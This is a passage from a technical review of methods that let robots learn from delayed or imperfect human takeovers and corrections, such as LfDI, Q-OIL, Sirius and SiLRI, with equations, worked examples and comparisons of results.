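The window $w$ is the number of past steps the tally covers, for example 30, and the threshold $\alpha$ is how much error the operator tolerates before taking over. Suppose each drifting step in the peg episode adds 0.21 to the tally and each sound step adds nothing. With $\alpha=1$, the tally passes the threshold after five steps of drift, and the operator takes over at step 45. With $\alpha=3$, it takes 15 steps of drift, and the operator takes over at step 55, as in the original episode.

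People can't report $\alpha$ exactly, but they often know afterwards that they were late. LfDI therefore asks the operator to give each takeover one of four labels. For driving, they mean:

| Label | State of the car at the takeover |
|---|---|
| 1 | A minor mistake, such as a slight slowdown |
| 2 | A serious mistake, such as one that would cause a crash within ten steps |
| 3 | A critical state in which only immediate action can prevent failure |
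| 4 | Already crashed, or past saving |

The operator can add these labels after all the driving is finished.

LfDI then compares short segments of driving. Let $\sigma_i$ be a segment that ended in a takeover at threshold $\alpha_i$, and $\sigma_j$ a segment in which the operator, at threshold $\alpha_j$, never stepped in. If $\alpha_i$ is at least as high as $\alpha_j$, the total costs must satisfy

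$$c^{*}(\sigma_i)>\alpha_i\ge\alpha_j\ge c^{*}(\sigma_j)$$

so the segment with the takeover contains more error. For instance, a takeover labelled 3 outranks a quiet segment recorded at threshold 2. But a takeover labelled 1 tells LfDI nothing about a quiet segment recorded at threshold 3, where the operator may have let quite a lot of error pass.

A neural network $c(s,a)$ learns to reproduce these rankings. The model gives the probability that $\sigma_i$ costs more as

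$$P(\sigma_i>\sigma_j)=\frac{e^{\sum c(\sigma_i)}}{e^{\sum c(\sigma_i)}+e^{\sum c(\sigma_j)}}$$

where the sums run over the steps of each segment, and training minimises $-\ln P$ for every pair with a known order. If the network gives the takeover segment a total of 2 and the quiet one a total of 1, the probability is 73% and the loss 0.31. With the totals the wrong way round, the loss is 1.31.

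These comparisons can separate the drift from the sound approach before it, which a fixed window can't. A segment covering steps 25 to 54 contains 15 sound steps and 15 drifting ones. Similar sound steps also appear in many quiet segments, which training pushes towards low totals. The network can give this segment a high total and the quiet ones low totals only by putting most of the cost on the drift.

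Rankings alone fix only which totals are higher, so they leave the network free to learn strange costs for individual actions. LfDI adds a second loss to pin these down. It takes an action $a^{*}$ by the operator, adds random noise $\epsilon$ and trains the network to output the size of that noise:

$$L_{\text{expert}}=\big(c(s,a^{*}+\epsilon)-\lVert\epsilon\rVert\big)^2$$

If the operator steers 2 degrees left and the program changes this to 5, the cost should be 3. The cost network trains on a weighted sum of the ranking loss and a loss for deviating from this target, plus a small penalty on large network weights.

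Finally, LfDI trains a new policy $\pi$ from scratch by minimising

$$L_{\pi}=c(s,\pi(s))^2+\lVert\pi(s)-a^{*}\rVert^2+\lambda_\pi\lVert\theta_\pi\rVert^2$$

The first term favours low-penalty actions in every recorded state. The second trains the policy to copy the operator, so it applies only where the operator was in control. The third again keeps the network's weights small. At step 40 of the peg episode there is no operator action to copy, but the first term can still steer the policy away from drifting.

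### Results on simulated roads

The LfDI team tested the method with human operators on three simple driving simulations. In Highway, the car had to get as far as possible through traffic within a time limit. In Roundabout and Intersection, it had to reach a particular exit. The failure rates below count episodes in which the car collided, left the road or drove on the wrong side. An episode can also run out of time without failing or finishing.

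| Method | Highway: failed | Highway: distance | Roundabout: failed | Roundabout: finished | Intersection: failed | Intersection: finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 34% | 928 | 24% | 72% | 40% | 51% |
| HG-DAgger | 85% | 510 | 36% | 61% | 45% | 52% |
| EIL | 100% | 130 | 30% | 61% | 44% | 48% |
| Separate rankings | 83% | 513 | 32% | 65% | 46% | 51% |

In the "separate rankings" version, people compared pairs of driving segments directly. This version used at least as many answers as there were takeovers, so LfDI's advantage over it can't come just from asking people for more information.

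On Highway, LfDI failed far less often than the other methods and covered almost twice the distance of the next best, at only slightly lower speed. All the methods learned from the same kind of takeover data, which operators produced while supervising a policy trained with HG-DAgger. However, LfDI also used recordings of the car driving unsupervised, which HG-DAgger can't learn from. Without those recordings, LfDI's failure rate rose to 50%, which is the fairer figure to compare with HG-DAgger's 85%.

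Further tests on Highway show how much each part of LfDI contributes. When the team replaced the operators' own labels with the delay level it had asked them to aim for, the failure rate rose from 34% to 58%, though LfDI still beat every other method. Neither the rankings nor the noise-based loss worked well alone, with failure rates of 99% for the rankings and 84% for the noise-based loss.

EIL's 100% crash rate is weak evidence about EIL as Spencer and colleagues designed it. The LfDI team tried windows of 5 and 30 steps. Labelling every step inside the 30-step window as bad worked poorly, and so did labelling every step outside the 5-step window as good. The version in the table instead labels only the steps outside the 30-step window, all of them as good. With so many steps labelled good and apparently none labelled bad, it is not surprising that this car drove fastest and always crashed.

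The gains on the other two roads were smaller. At the intersection, LfDI finished no more often than HG-DAgger and failed 5 percentage points less often, a gap not much larger than one standard deviation. Part of the reason is that other cars in the simulator sometimes crash into each other and block the road, so even an expert can't always finish. The highway also had over 2,200 takeovers, more than double the number on either of the other roads. LfDI learns from takeovers, so it may need a lot of them.

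On Humanoid, LfDI scored 3,863 from 150 takeovers with long delays. HG-DAgger scored 3,344 from the same kind of data and 4,165 from prompt takeovers, so LfDI recovered a little over three fifths of the score that HG-DAgger lost to the delay. The version of LfDI with separate rankings scored 3,739, well within one standard deviation of LfDI's score.

### How realistic is this kind of delay?

LfDI models a late operator as a tolerant one, who takes over only when the cost exceeds a high threshold. This fits someone who waits to see whether the robot will recover, as the team saw its own operators do, but it fits slow reflexes less well. If the peg suddenly jammed, the cost of that single step could exceed any threshold, so the modeled operator would react at once, while a person with a one-second reaction time would still be a second late.

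Some of the lateness in the Highway data is real, because people sometimes failed to react in time. But operators also had a target level of delay, which the team raised as the policy improved because it expected people to relax as they came to trust a robot. However, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, cite their own earlier finding that people tend to step in earlier, and sometimes needlessly, when a robot seems more competent. If this holds for driving, the longest real delays would come early in training, when the policy is worst.

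LfDI also assumes that every correction is ideal. The noise-based loss doesn't penalize the operator's own actions, and the policy loss trains the policy to copy them. LfDI would learn from the peg episode to stop drifting, but also to hesitate beside the hole. All the tests used simulated driving or walking. The driving policies controlled only acceleration and steering, and none of the tests involved a robot arm or contact with objects.

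### When every takeover comes a fixed time late

An alternative is to simulate reaction time directly by delaying each takeover. Pronovost and colleagues did this in the lunar lander experiments where delay nearly eliminated RLIF's successes. Their simulated supervisor stopped the craft a fixed number of steps after its rule for intervening was met, or at the last step if the episode ended sooner. The longest delay was 32 steps, or 0.64 seconds at the simulator's 50 steps per second, which is well within the range of human delays.

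With this shift, the stop comes 32 steps after the mistake even if the craft has recovered by then, in which case the penalty falls on a good action in a safe state. The critic's only input is the current state, so it can't connect the stop with the earlier mistake. The test is harsher than real supervision in that a person who saw the craft recover would often not intervene, but it is easier in that the delay never varies.

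These stops ended the episode, so the experiment had no corrections to copy. For methods that do copy corrections, Bi and colleagues proposed a different remedy in 2020. According to Spencer and colleagues, the method trains on the human-controlled steps, as HG-DAgger does, but accounts for reaction time with a two-level policy built around sub-goals. This probably helps because a sub-goal such as "above the hole" stays correct however late the operator moves towards it, while the exact movement needed changes as the robot drifts.

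### Allowing for delays without measuring them

In GAINS, Zhang and colleagues use a reward of +10 for success and −1 for the step before a takeover, without asking for the operator's delay or simulating it. The critic estimates a spread of possible returns instead of a single average, which would hide how widely returns from the same action can vary when operators sometimes step in early and sometimes late.

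The robot then explores cautiously. It draws several candidate actions from its policy, averages the lower part of each one's predicted returns, and takes the action with the highest average. Suppose one action returns 10 half the time and −1 the other half, while another always returns 4. An ordinary critic scores the first higher because its overall average is 4.5. GAINS chooses the second because the lower half of its returns averages 4, compared with −1 for the first.

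In the simulated box-pushing task, removing this cautious choice cut the success rate by 13.4% and added an average of 28 safety violations during training. But too much caution also lowered success in a simple cube-picking task. When GAINS counted only the worst tenth of outcomes, its success rate after 4,000 training steps was 10% lower than with a more moderate setting.

The most relevant test is the real USB insertion task, where late takeovers probably contributed to RLIF's poor results. GAINS passed 90% success on this task and a spoon-picking task within 35 to 60 minutes. RLIF also learned from takeovers and had the same success reward, so GAINS probably did better because of how it handles the spread of outcomes. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the delays on the real robots, so it is unclear how late an operator can take over before GAINS stops working.

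## How can reinforcement learning use corrections without being held to them?

A clumsy correction can still be worth learning from. In the peg episode, the operator gets the peg into the hole, which a robot exploring alone might not manage for hours. HG-DAgger would learn the insertion along with the hesitation and the detour. HIL-SERL could eventually improve on both, but perhaps only after more practice than anyone has time to supervise.

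Several methods try to get the early benefit of corrections without the lasting drawbacks. They let corrections influence which actions the robot tries first, or the initial values of its critic, but the final ranking of actions depends on a task reward, such as a reward of 1 for seating a peg.

### Two forerunners

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, describe PVP, a method they first presented in 2023. PVP puts corrections straight into the critic but uses no task reward, so the operator still has the last word. During a takeover it records both the operator's action $a^{\text{op}}$ and the action $a^{\text{rob}}$ that the robot would have taken. It then trains the critic to value them at 1 and −1, by minimising

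$$\big(Q(s,a^{\text{op}})-1\big)^2+\big(Q(s,a^{\text{rob}})+1\big)^2$$

A second loss applies to every recorded step, including those the robot took alone. It pulls $Q(s,a)$ towards $\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, the discounted value of the best action in the next state. This spreads the labels to states where nobody intervened.

PVP assumes that the operator is always attentive and always shows a desirable action. In the peg episode, the seven hesitant steps would get the same label of 1 as the final push into the hole. The drift would also get high values. With a discount factor of 0.99, the second loss pulls the value of step 54 towards 0.99, because the best action at step 55 is the operator's, which is labelled 1. It pulls the value of step 40 towards 0.86. The −1 labels apply only to the actions the robot would have taken from step 55 onwards.

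PVP worked well when people were attentive and took over promptly. In a driving simulator, with a person at the keyboard for 14,600 of 40,000 training steps, PVP reached its destination in 86% of test episodes, compared with 5% for HG-DAgger with 39,000 human steps. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) added a behaviour cloning term to create PVP4Real, which trained real robots from scratch within 15 minutes, about seven of them under supervision. A wheeled robot trained this way avoided a person walking around it in 90% of 20 trials, compared with 45% for plain behaviour cloning. PVP4Real treats human actions as optimal, which is a reasonable approximation when steering down a corridor with a joystick.

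TS2C makes the opposite assumption about the corrector. Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, let a mediocre teacher supervise a student, and the teacher takes over only when the student's action looks clearly worse by estimated value:

$$V^{T}(s)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q^{T}(s,a)\big]>\varepsilon$$

Here $V^{T}(s)$ is the value of letting the teacher drive from state $s$, and $Q^{T}(s,a)$ is the value of taking the student's action once and then letting the teacher drive. If the teacher would stay behind a slow car and the student pulls out to overtake, a rule that requires their actions to match would stop the student. TS2C allows the manoeuvre if its estimated value is high enough. The student learns from the task reward, minus a penalty on the step before each takeover, so it doesn't have to drive like the teacher.

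Xue and colleagues prove that when a mixture of teacher and student drives during training, its return falls below the teacher's by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The teacher's skill does not limit how high the return can be. In their driving simulations, students reached similar performance within 200,000 steps under strong, medium and weak teachers, while two older methods did much worse under the weaker teachers.

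But the teacher in TS2C is a trained policy, not a person. TS2C decides when the teacher intervenes using Q-values estimated by ten networks, which first learn from 50,000 steps of the teacher driving with added noise. These decisions are instant and require access to the task reward. TS2C therefore shows that a teacher's poor steering need not limit the learner when numerical value estimates trigger interventions promptly, but it leaves open what to do with a human operator.

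### Q-OIL's bonus for takeovers

The simplest way to make a robot try what a person did is to reward it for doing so. Peng and colleagues tested a version of this before settling on PVP, giving a reward of 1 for every step under human control. The policy learned nothing useful, however much help people gave. It learned to misbehave, because that made a person take over, which earned the most reward.

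*Q-OIL* uses the same kind of reward but stops it from spreading. It builds on optimistic exploration, an old idea in reinforcement learning in which the robot overrates actions that might turn out well, tries them, and corrects its estimates from experience. Q-OIL overrates the operator's actions by adding a bonus $b$ of 0.025 to the task reward at each step of a takeover.

Q-OIL trains two critics on the replay buffer. The task critic $Q_{\text{task}}$ ignores the bonus and learns in the standard way:

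$$L_{\text{task}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q_{\text{task}}(s,a)-r-\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')\big)^2\Big]$$

The optimistic critic $Q_{\text{opt}}$ adds the bonus for the current step but takes its estimate of the future from the task critic:

$$L_{\text{opt}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a)-r-b\,m-\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')\big)^2\Big]$$

In both losses, $a'$ is an action drawn from the current policy in the next state $s'$, and $m$ is 1 if the operator was in control and 0 otherwise. The difference is in the last term, where an ordinary critic would use its own estimate of the next state's value, including the bonus, and pass the bonus back one step at a time.

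The policy then learns to choose actions that the optimistic critic rates highly, with a small cloning term that nudges it towards the operator's recorded actions:

$$L_{\pi}=-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{takeovers}}\big[\log\pi(a^{\text{op}}\mid s)\big],\qquad \lambda=0.1$$

The bonus is meant to fade on its own. Training samples the replay buffer uniformly, so the share of samples with a bonus falls as takeovers become rare. The average bonus for an individual action can fall in the same way. If the operator makes a movement once and the robot later repeats it three times unaided, only one of the four records contains the bonus, and the average for that movement drops from 0.025 to about 0.006. Once nearly all the records come from the robot, the two critics should agree.

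### The leak in the peg episode

Q-OIL's usual discount factor is 0.99. With that setting, the last step of the drift, step 54, has a task value of $0.99^{36}$, or about 0.70, because the peg seats 36 steps later. A single critic would also count the bonuses from all 36 steps of the takeover:

$$0.025\times\big(0.99+0.99^2+\cdots+0.99^{36}\big)\approx 0.75$$

By drifting, the robot would therefore earn more from the rescue bonuses than from the task. The table compares the critics, assuming their learned estimates match how the rest of the episode went. Its top row shows the alternative in which the robot goes straight in from step 40 and seats the peg at step 65.

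| Action | Task critic | Optimistic critic | Single critic with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 40: go straight to the hole | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Step 40: start to drift | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.26 |
| Step 54: keep drifting | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.45 |
| Step 55: operator's first action | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.46 |

At step 40, the single critic scores drifting higher than going straight, 1.26 to 0.78. The robot would learn to get into trouble so that somebody rescues it, as in the failed PVP experiment. With separate critics, going straight scores higher, and the operator's actions still get a small advantage in the states where the operator acted.

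This fixes only the part of the problem that the bonus creates. Even without the bonus, plain replay can credit the robot's mistakes for the operator's success, and the task critic still does this. Q-OIL does not mark the drift as bad, so the robot has to learn from experience that it can get 0.78.

The team tested the separation by varying the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5 on three simulated arm tasks with a simulated operator. The average success rate stayed roughly constant with two critics but fell as the bonus grew with one. This is consistent with the peg episode, where the leak into step 54 would be 0.30 with the smallest bonus and 15 with the largest. In a toy problem on a 20-by-20 grid, the bonus spread to every visited square and the single-critic learner got stuck on its way to the goal.

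In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep takeovers out of the critic's targets for a different reason. Their system, WHIRL, learns to predict how likely the operator is to be in control at the next step and steers the policy away from actions that make this likely. They leave the prediction out of the reward because it reflects the operator's habits and attention as well as real danger. If they included it, the critic would carry the influence of those habits back to all the earlier steps, which could change which policy looks best.

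On five tasks with a 16-jointed robot hand, WHIRL's success rates were 15 to 30 percentage points higher than those of the best alternative. Each result comes from one operator and one training run. Without the risk term, takeovers declined more slowly on both tasks where Yin and colleagues tested this. But they did not test the design they argue against, and RLIF is designed to let its penalty spread back to earlier actions so that it reaches the start of the drift. The case for separation is therefore stronger for a bonus, which rewards the mistakes before a takeover, than for a penalty.

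### How Q-OIL compares with other methods

*Q-OIL* reports four sets of comparisons. The competing methods include Sirius, which clones both the operator's and the robot's actions but weights them differently, and BC+RL, which combines reinforcement learning with a cloning term on the corrections. BC+RL is identical to Q-OIL with the bonus set to zero.

| Setting | Operator | Compared with | Result for Q-OIL |
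|---|---|---|---|
| Three simulated arm tasks | Simulated | HIL-SERL, HG-DAgger, Sirius, PVP, RLIF, BC+RL | Higher success with less practice |
| Two simulated arm tasks | Four people | HIL-SERL, HG-DAgger, RLIF, BC+RL | Higher success with fewer takeovers |
| Three tasks on a real Franka arm | One person | Other reinforcement learning methods | 10 to 50% higher success, almost 30% less human effort |
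| Two tasks on a real two-armed robot | A person | BC+RL, the pretrained policy alone | Full task 50% against 0%, and 70% against 30%, for BC+RL |

The four people supervised the robot as it learned to lift a block and to move a can. Training lasted 8,000 steps on the lifting task and 12,000 on the can task, and the team narrowed the range of starting positions to save time. HG-DAgger made some progress but copied too many poor corrections. Without its cloning term, Q-OIL was slower and less consistent on the longer task. The 48 runs were enough for each person to train each version once per task. No person supervised Sirius or PVP, so the evidence for Q-OIL's advantage over those two comes only from the simulated operator.

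On the Franka arm, the tasks were dropping a pen into a bowl, undoing a shirt button and inserting a peg. Q-OIL's policies also worked faster, with about 90% more successes per 1,000 steps on average. The team tested each policy in only 10 to 20 attempts, so a single attempt can change a success rate by 5 to 10 percentage points.

The two-armed robot started with a pretrained vision-language-action (VLA) model, a large policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The team tuned the model on 25 demonstrations per task, froze it, and trained a small second policy to adjust its actions. These runs used a bonus of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.97. In one task, the robot had to pick up a bottle, stretch open the side pocket of a backpack and push the bottle in. In the other, it had to take a test tube of coffee beans from a rack and pour them into a beaker.

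Both learning methods greatly improved performance on the easier first stage of each task, picking up the bottle or handing over the tube. The methods differed at the hard stage, where Q-OIL completed the bag task in half of its 30 attempts and BC+RL never did. BC+RL differs from Q-OIL only in lacking the bonus, so this is the best evidence on real hardware that the bonus helps.

The coffee result is much weaker because the 70% and 30% success rates come from only ten attempts each. Two equally good policies would differ by at least that much about 18% of the time. The team also seems to have trained each method only once per task, so even the clear difference on the bag task could partly reflect a good or bad training run.

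These comparisons mostly measure how quickly a method learns early in training. HIL-SERL usually trains for 1 to 2.5 hours, which is 36,000 to 90,000 steps at ten steps a second. The Franka runs stopped at about 10,000 steps, except on one task where the team gave the competing methods extra time. Q-OIL makes much better use of a short training run, but the real-robot tests don't show whether HIL-SERL would catch up or overtake it later.

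### Does the operator's influence really disappear?

According to the Q-OIL paper, the method's optimistic critic causes no lasting bias because the bonus vanishes as takeovers cease. But while the bonus lasts, it can favour the operator's bad habits. Suppose that at step 55 the robot could start inserting at once, with a task value of 0.70. Hesitating for one step first would lower this value by about 0.007. But because the operator hesitated there, hesitating carries the bonus of 0.025, which is larger than the loss, so the optimistic critic prefers it.

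A simple bound shows how far the bonus has to shrink. A policy that always takes the action with the highest optimistic value can lose at most $b$ per step compared with the best action. Added up over the future with discounting, the total loss is at most

$$\frac{b}{1-\gamma}=\frac{0.025}{1-0.99}=2.5$$

No policy can earn more than 1 on this task, so the bonus at full strength gives no useful guarantee. Keeping the worst-case loss below 0.1 would require reducing the average bonus to 0.001, 4% of its starting size. Actual losses should be far smaller, since operators don't choose the most harmful action available.

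The fading can also be slow because it depends on the share of takeover steps in the whole buffer. Suppose the operator controls 2,000 of the first 5,000 steps and never has to intervene again. After 10,000 total steps, a fifth of the buffer still carries the bonus. The share falls to 4% only after 50,000.

Takeovers don't always stop. In the two VLA runs, the operator controlled 18.1% and 10.7% of all training steps, and the finished policies still failed in 50% and 30% of attempts, so the operator would have had good reason to keep stepping in. Even a successful policy may need occasional help. WHIRL's takeovers fell to zero on the picking tasks, but on a drawer-pulling task the operator still controlled 1.8% of recent steps at the end of training, even though the policy succeeded in 19 of 20 unaided trials. These takeovers were mostly brief corrections at the edge of the arm's reach. An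 operator who steps in out of habit would also keep the bonus in effect.

The argument also depends on a reliable success signal, since the task critic learns from the reward even when it is wrong. For the pen task, the reward came from a trained classifier. If it mistook a pen resting on the rim for a pen in the bowl, Q-OIL would learn to leave pens on the rim, and the bonus would not prevent this. In PVP's driving tests, success fell from 86% to 76% in one simulator and from 73% to 47% in another when Peng and colleagues added the simulator's standard reward. They suggest that the reward may not have matched what people wanted from the car. The versions with the reward seem to have had only one run each, but the results show that a task reward is not always a better training signal than the operator's corrections.

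Corrections also influence Q-OIL's policy through the cloning term, in addition to the bonus. This term draws its samples from a separate store of corrections, so its weight stays at 0.1 even if the last takeover was hours ago. Under the loss as written, making the operator's actions ten times as likely lowers the loss by $0.1\times\ln 10$, or about 0.23, which is more than the difference of 0.17 between going straight and drifting at step 40. The claim of no lasting bias applies to the optimistic critic, not to the cloning term.

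A test by Luo and colleagues for ReF-HIL suggests that permanent imitation can be costly. ReF-HIL learns a reference policy from successful human experience and uses it to guide the critic early on. If $I(s)$ is the value that this experience suggests for the reference action, and $B(s)$ is the critic's current estimate, training adds the loss

$$\max\big(0,\;I(s)-B(s)\big)^2$$

ReF-HIL penalizes the critic for rating the human's action too low, but not for rating it higher. It also learns which actions are close to those people have taken. It pulls the policy back towards the reference action only outside this region, so within it the policy can follow the critic.

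For the test, the team also added an imitation penalty inside the region, weighted equally with the reinforcement learning objective. The task was to route two branches of a cable into their slots. Early in training, takeovers fell at a similar rate with and without the penalty. After about 70 minutes, the version with the penalty succeeded 45% of the time, and the operator still controlled 11.3% of its steps. The version without the penalty succeeded 90% of the time and needed no takeovers. Late in training, one of its unaided runs took 57 steps, while the shortest of the 20 human demonstrations took 61.

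Each version had only one training run, and the penalty was probably much stronger than Q-OIL's cloning term, though the two weights aren't directly comparable. Removing the penalty also leaves some restrictions in place. On a gear assembly task, success rose from 95% to 100% when the team dropped the region altogether. Luo and colleagues think this may happen when corrections are inconsistent and the task needs only small adjustments.

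Early in training, when the robot knows little, even a rough correction can be worth copying. With a fixed cloning weight, the robot imitates that correction, a skilled insertion and seven steps of hesitation equally strongly. Zhao and colleagues instead vary the strength of imitation by state, according to how uncertain the human corrections are there.

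## How can a learner decide how far to trust each correction?

Nobody labels which parts of a correction are worth copying, but the recordings show who was in control at each step, how much people's actions vary in similar situations, and, if several people share the job, which of them was steering. The learner can use these as clues, along with the critic's estimates once training is under way.

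### One weight for each kind of data

The simplest scheme gives all corrections one weight and all other data another. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) presents one such scheme, Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), a form of behaviour cloning that copies the robot's own actions as well as the operator's. HG-DAgger discards the robot's actions, and Mandlekar and colleagues argue that this lets the policy change so much between training rounds that it starts making new mistakes. Copying the robot's actions keeps each new policy close to the last one.

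The robot usually acts for many more steps than the operator, so IWR multiplies the weight of every correction by

$$\alpha=\frac{\text{number of robot steps}}{\text{number of operator steps}}$$

which makes the two groups count equally overall. If the peg episode were the whole dataset, with 54 robot steps and 36 operator steps, each operator step would count 1.5 times as much as each robot step. The extra weight makes sense because people tend to take over where a task leaves little room for error, such as the moment when a pod has to enter a coffee machine.

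In simulation, one remote operator used a smartphone to supervise an arm that had to put a rod through a ring. IWR reached 87.3% success and HG-DAgger 75.3%. IWR without the balancing reached 74.7%, so adding the robot's actions did not help unless training gave the corrections more weight. With three operators on a coffee machine task, IWR averaged 87.5% and HG-DAgger 69.6%. When Mandlekar and colleagues trained IWR on the data that HG-DAgger had collected, it scored 87.3% on the rod task and 85.6% on the coffee task, so nearly all of its lead came from how it used the data.

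IWR would still copy the drift in steps 40 to 54, though. Sirius, a system that Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) describe in *Robot Learning on the Job*, avoids this by sorting the data into four classes: demonstrations, corrections, the robot's actions just before a takeover, and its other actions. Each class $c$ gets the weight

$$w(c)=\frac{P^{*}(c)}{P(c)}$$

where $P(c)$ is the class's actual share of the data and $P^{*}(c)$ is the share it should have in training. Corrections get a share of 50%, pre-takeover actions get nothing, and demonstrations keep the share they already had. The robot's other actions make up the rest. The table works this out for an invented dataset.

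| Class | Actual share | Share in Sirius | Weight per step in Sirius | Weight per step in IWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 20% | 20% | 1 | 0.56 |
| Corrections | 10% | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| Pre-takeover actions | 5% | 0% | 0 | 0.56 |
| Other robot actions | 65% | 30% | 0.46 | 0.56 |

Sirius counts the last 15 actions before a takeover as pre-takeover actions, because the team's operator took about two seconds to react, during which the robot made roughly 15 moves. In the peg episode, this window gives the whole drift a weight of zero, but the close fit is partly luck. The peg robot acts ten times a second, so a two-second window would cover 20 steps and also remove steps 35 to 39, when the approach was still sound.

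Such an error does little harm in Sirius, which only loses five good examples. EIL would teach the robot to avoid those five steps, because it labels steps before a takeover as bad. But with Sirius, the robot learns nothing from the drift about what to avoid. If the operator reacts later than expected, the robot also learns to copy the early part of the drift, because Sirius treats it as ordinary robot data.

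Weighting by class can give too much weight to poor corrections. The hesitation in steps 55 to 61 counts as correction, so each of those steps gets almost 11 times the weight of a step from the robot's sound approach.

In 2022, Sirius beat the best existing methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on a real arm over three rounds of supervised work. To find out which parts mattered, Liu and colleagues retrained it on first-round data from two simulated tasks. Success fell when they treated any of demonstrations, corrections or pre-takeover actions as ordinary robot data. Success was highest when corrections made up half of the training data.

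That best share may not carry over to other people, because each task had a single operator. A clumsier operator would presumably need a smaller share. The real-robot results also come from one training run per method.

### Trusting people where they act consistently

To separate good corrections from poor ones, Zhao and colleagues look at how much people's actions vary in each state. Their method, SiLRI (state-wise Lagrangian reinforcement learning from suboptimal interventions), relies more on imitation where people act consistently, as in picking up the decorative knot, and more on the task reward where their actions vary, as near the hook.

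SiLRI fits a Gaussian distribution to the human actions in its demonstrations and takeovers. For any state $s$, a neural network outputs the average human action $h(s)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(s)$, which is small where people act consistently. The robot then looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected reward $J(\pi)$ that stays within a certain distance of the average human action:

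$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert \pi(s)-h(s)\rVert\le \kappa\,\sigma(s)\ \text{ for every } s$$

The constant $\kappa$ sets how far the policy may stray for a given amount of human variation.

The working version of this rule is slightly different and compares the squared distance with a tolerance of $6\sigma+0.1$, where 6 is the number of action dimensions (three for movement and three for rotation) and $\sigma$ is the average standard deviation across them. Each dimension runs from −1 to 1.

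| Human behaviour | $\sigma$ | Tolerance on squared distance | Allowed distance | Allowed by the original rule with $\kappa=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Variable | 0.30 | 1.90 | 1.38 | 1.80 |

SiLRI therefore gives the robot more freedom where people vary, but the difference is smaller than under the original rule. Where people are consistent, the robot may stray about four times as far as that rule allows.

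A second network enforces the tolerance. It outputs a multiplier $\lambda(s)$, which can't go below zero and sets how strongly the policy imitates people in that state. The network learns by minimising

$$L_\lambda=-\lambda(s)\big(\lVert\pi(s)-h(s)\rVert^2-6\sigma(s)-0.1\big)$$

Suppose the policy's squared distance from the average human action is 0.50. In the consistent state, the bracket is 0.50 − 0.22, or 0.28, so training raises the multiplier. In the variable state it is 0.50 − 1.90, or −1.40, so training lowers the multiplier towards zero. The multiplier then enters the loss for the policy:

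$$L_\pi=\frac{-Q(s,\pi(s))+\lambda(s)\,\lVert\pi(s)-h(s)\rVert^2}{1+\lambda(s)}$$

Imitation gets 75% of the weight when the multiplier is 3 and 23% when it is 0.3, and the critic gets the rest. On a cabinet-opening task, the average multiplier quickly rose above 1 and later settled near 0.3, so the robot mostly imitated at first and then relied more on its critic.

Two precautions keep this stable. The multiplier network learns at a hundredth of the speed of the other networks, because its output could otherwise grow without limit. The Gaussian trains for only 50 steps after every 50 new human actions. If it trained constantly on the same few corrections, $\sigma$ could shrink almost to zero and tie the policy closely to the operator's actions in every state.

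### SiLRI's results

Zhao and colleagues tested SiLRI on eight tasks with two real arms: closing a bin, opening a cabinet, inserting a USB plug, pushing a T-shaped block, hanging the knot, moving bread, folding a rag and picking up a spoon. The version for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, has nine tasks. Training took 40 to 65 minutes per task. SiLRI reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed.

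On four tasks, the team gave each finished policy 15 attempts under normal conditions and 15 in which someone moved the object partway through. The comparison included HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL and ConRFT, which fine-tunes a pretrained VLA model with reinforcement learning and a small fixed imitation weight. Each cell gives the success rate without the disturbance, then with it.

| Task | SiLRI | ConRFT | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL |
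|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close bin | 100%, 93% | 100%, 47% | 93%, 7% | 93%, 33% |
| Push T-shaped block | 67%, 47% | 47%, 27% | 53%, 27% | 27%, 20% |
| Hang knot | 100%, 53% | 0%, 0% | 53%, 27% | 0%, 0% |
| Pick up spoon | 87%, 80% | 87%, 60% | 87%, 27% | 47%, 27% |

The strongest evidence for SiLRI under normal conditions comes from the knot task, where it succeeded 15 times and HG-DAgger succeeded eight times. On the T-shaped block, SiLRI had only two more successes than HG-DAgger, and on the spoon three methods tied. The methods differed more clearly under the disturbances. SiLRI's largest drop was on the knot, mainly because it failed to close the gripper. SiLRI uses plain cloning to control the gripper, so the adjustable weight doesn't affect that part of the policy.

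The SiLRI paper also reports tests of two modified versions of the method on the bin task. With the multiplier fixed at 0.5, the robot could close the bin unaided after ten minutes, about as soon as with full SiLRI, but its performance declined as it received more poor corrections. Without imitation, the robot performed about as well as with full SiLRI but took 13 minutes longer to reach that level. Imitation therefore sped up learning, and adjusting its strength prevented the later decline.

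These tests don't show that human variation is the right basis for the adjustment. A multiplier would also fall over time if every state had the same tolerance, because the policy comes to resemble the operator. Zhao and colleagues did not test a version with uniform tolerance, so part of SiLRI's benefit may come from the gradual shift away from imitation rather than from the differences in tolerance between states.

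In a direct test of operator skill, two people supervised training on the T-shaped block. The skilled operator needed an average of 99 steps to complete the task, and the unskilled one needed 125. Over the last ten minutes of an hour's training, SiLRI succeeded about 74% of the time across the two operators. HG-DAgger averaged 63%, but its confidence interval extended down to 40%.

The result is consistent with SiLRI depending less on operator skill, but the test included only two operators and one training run with each. The effect of a bad operator therefore can't be separated from that of an unlucky run. The less skilled operator was also only about a quarter slower, so the test is weak evidence about operators who often fail.

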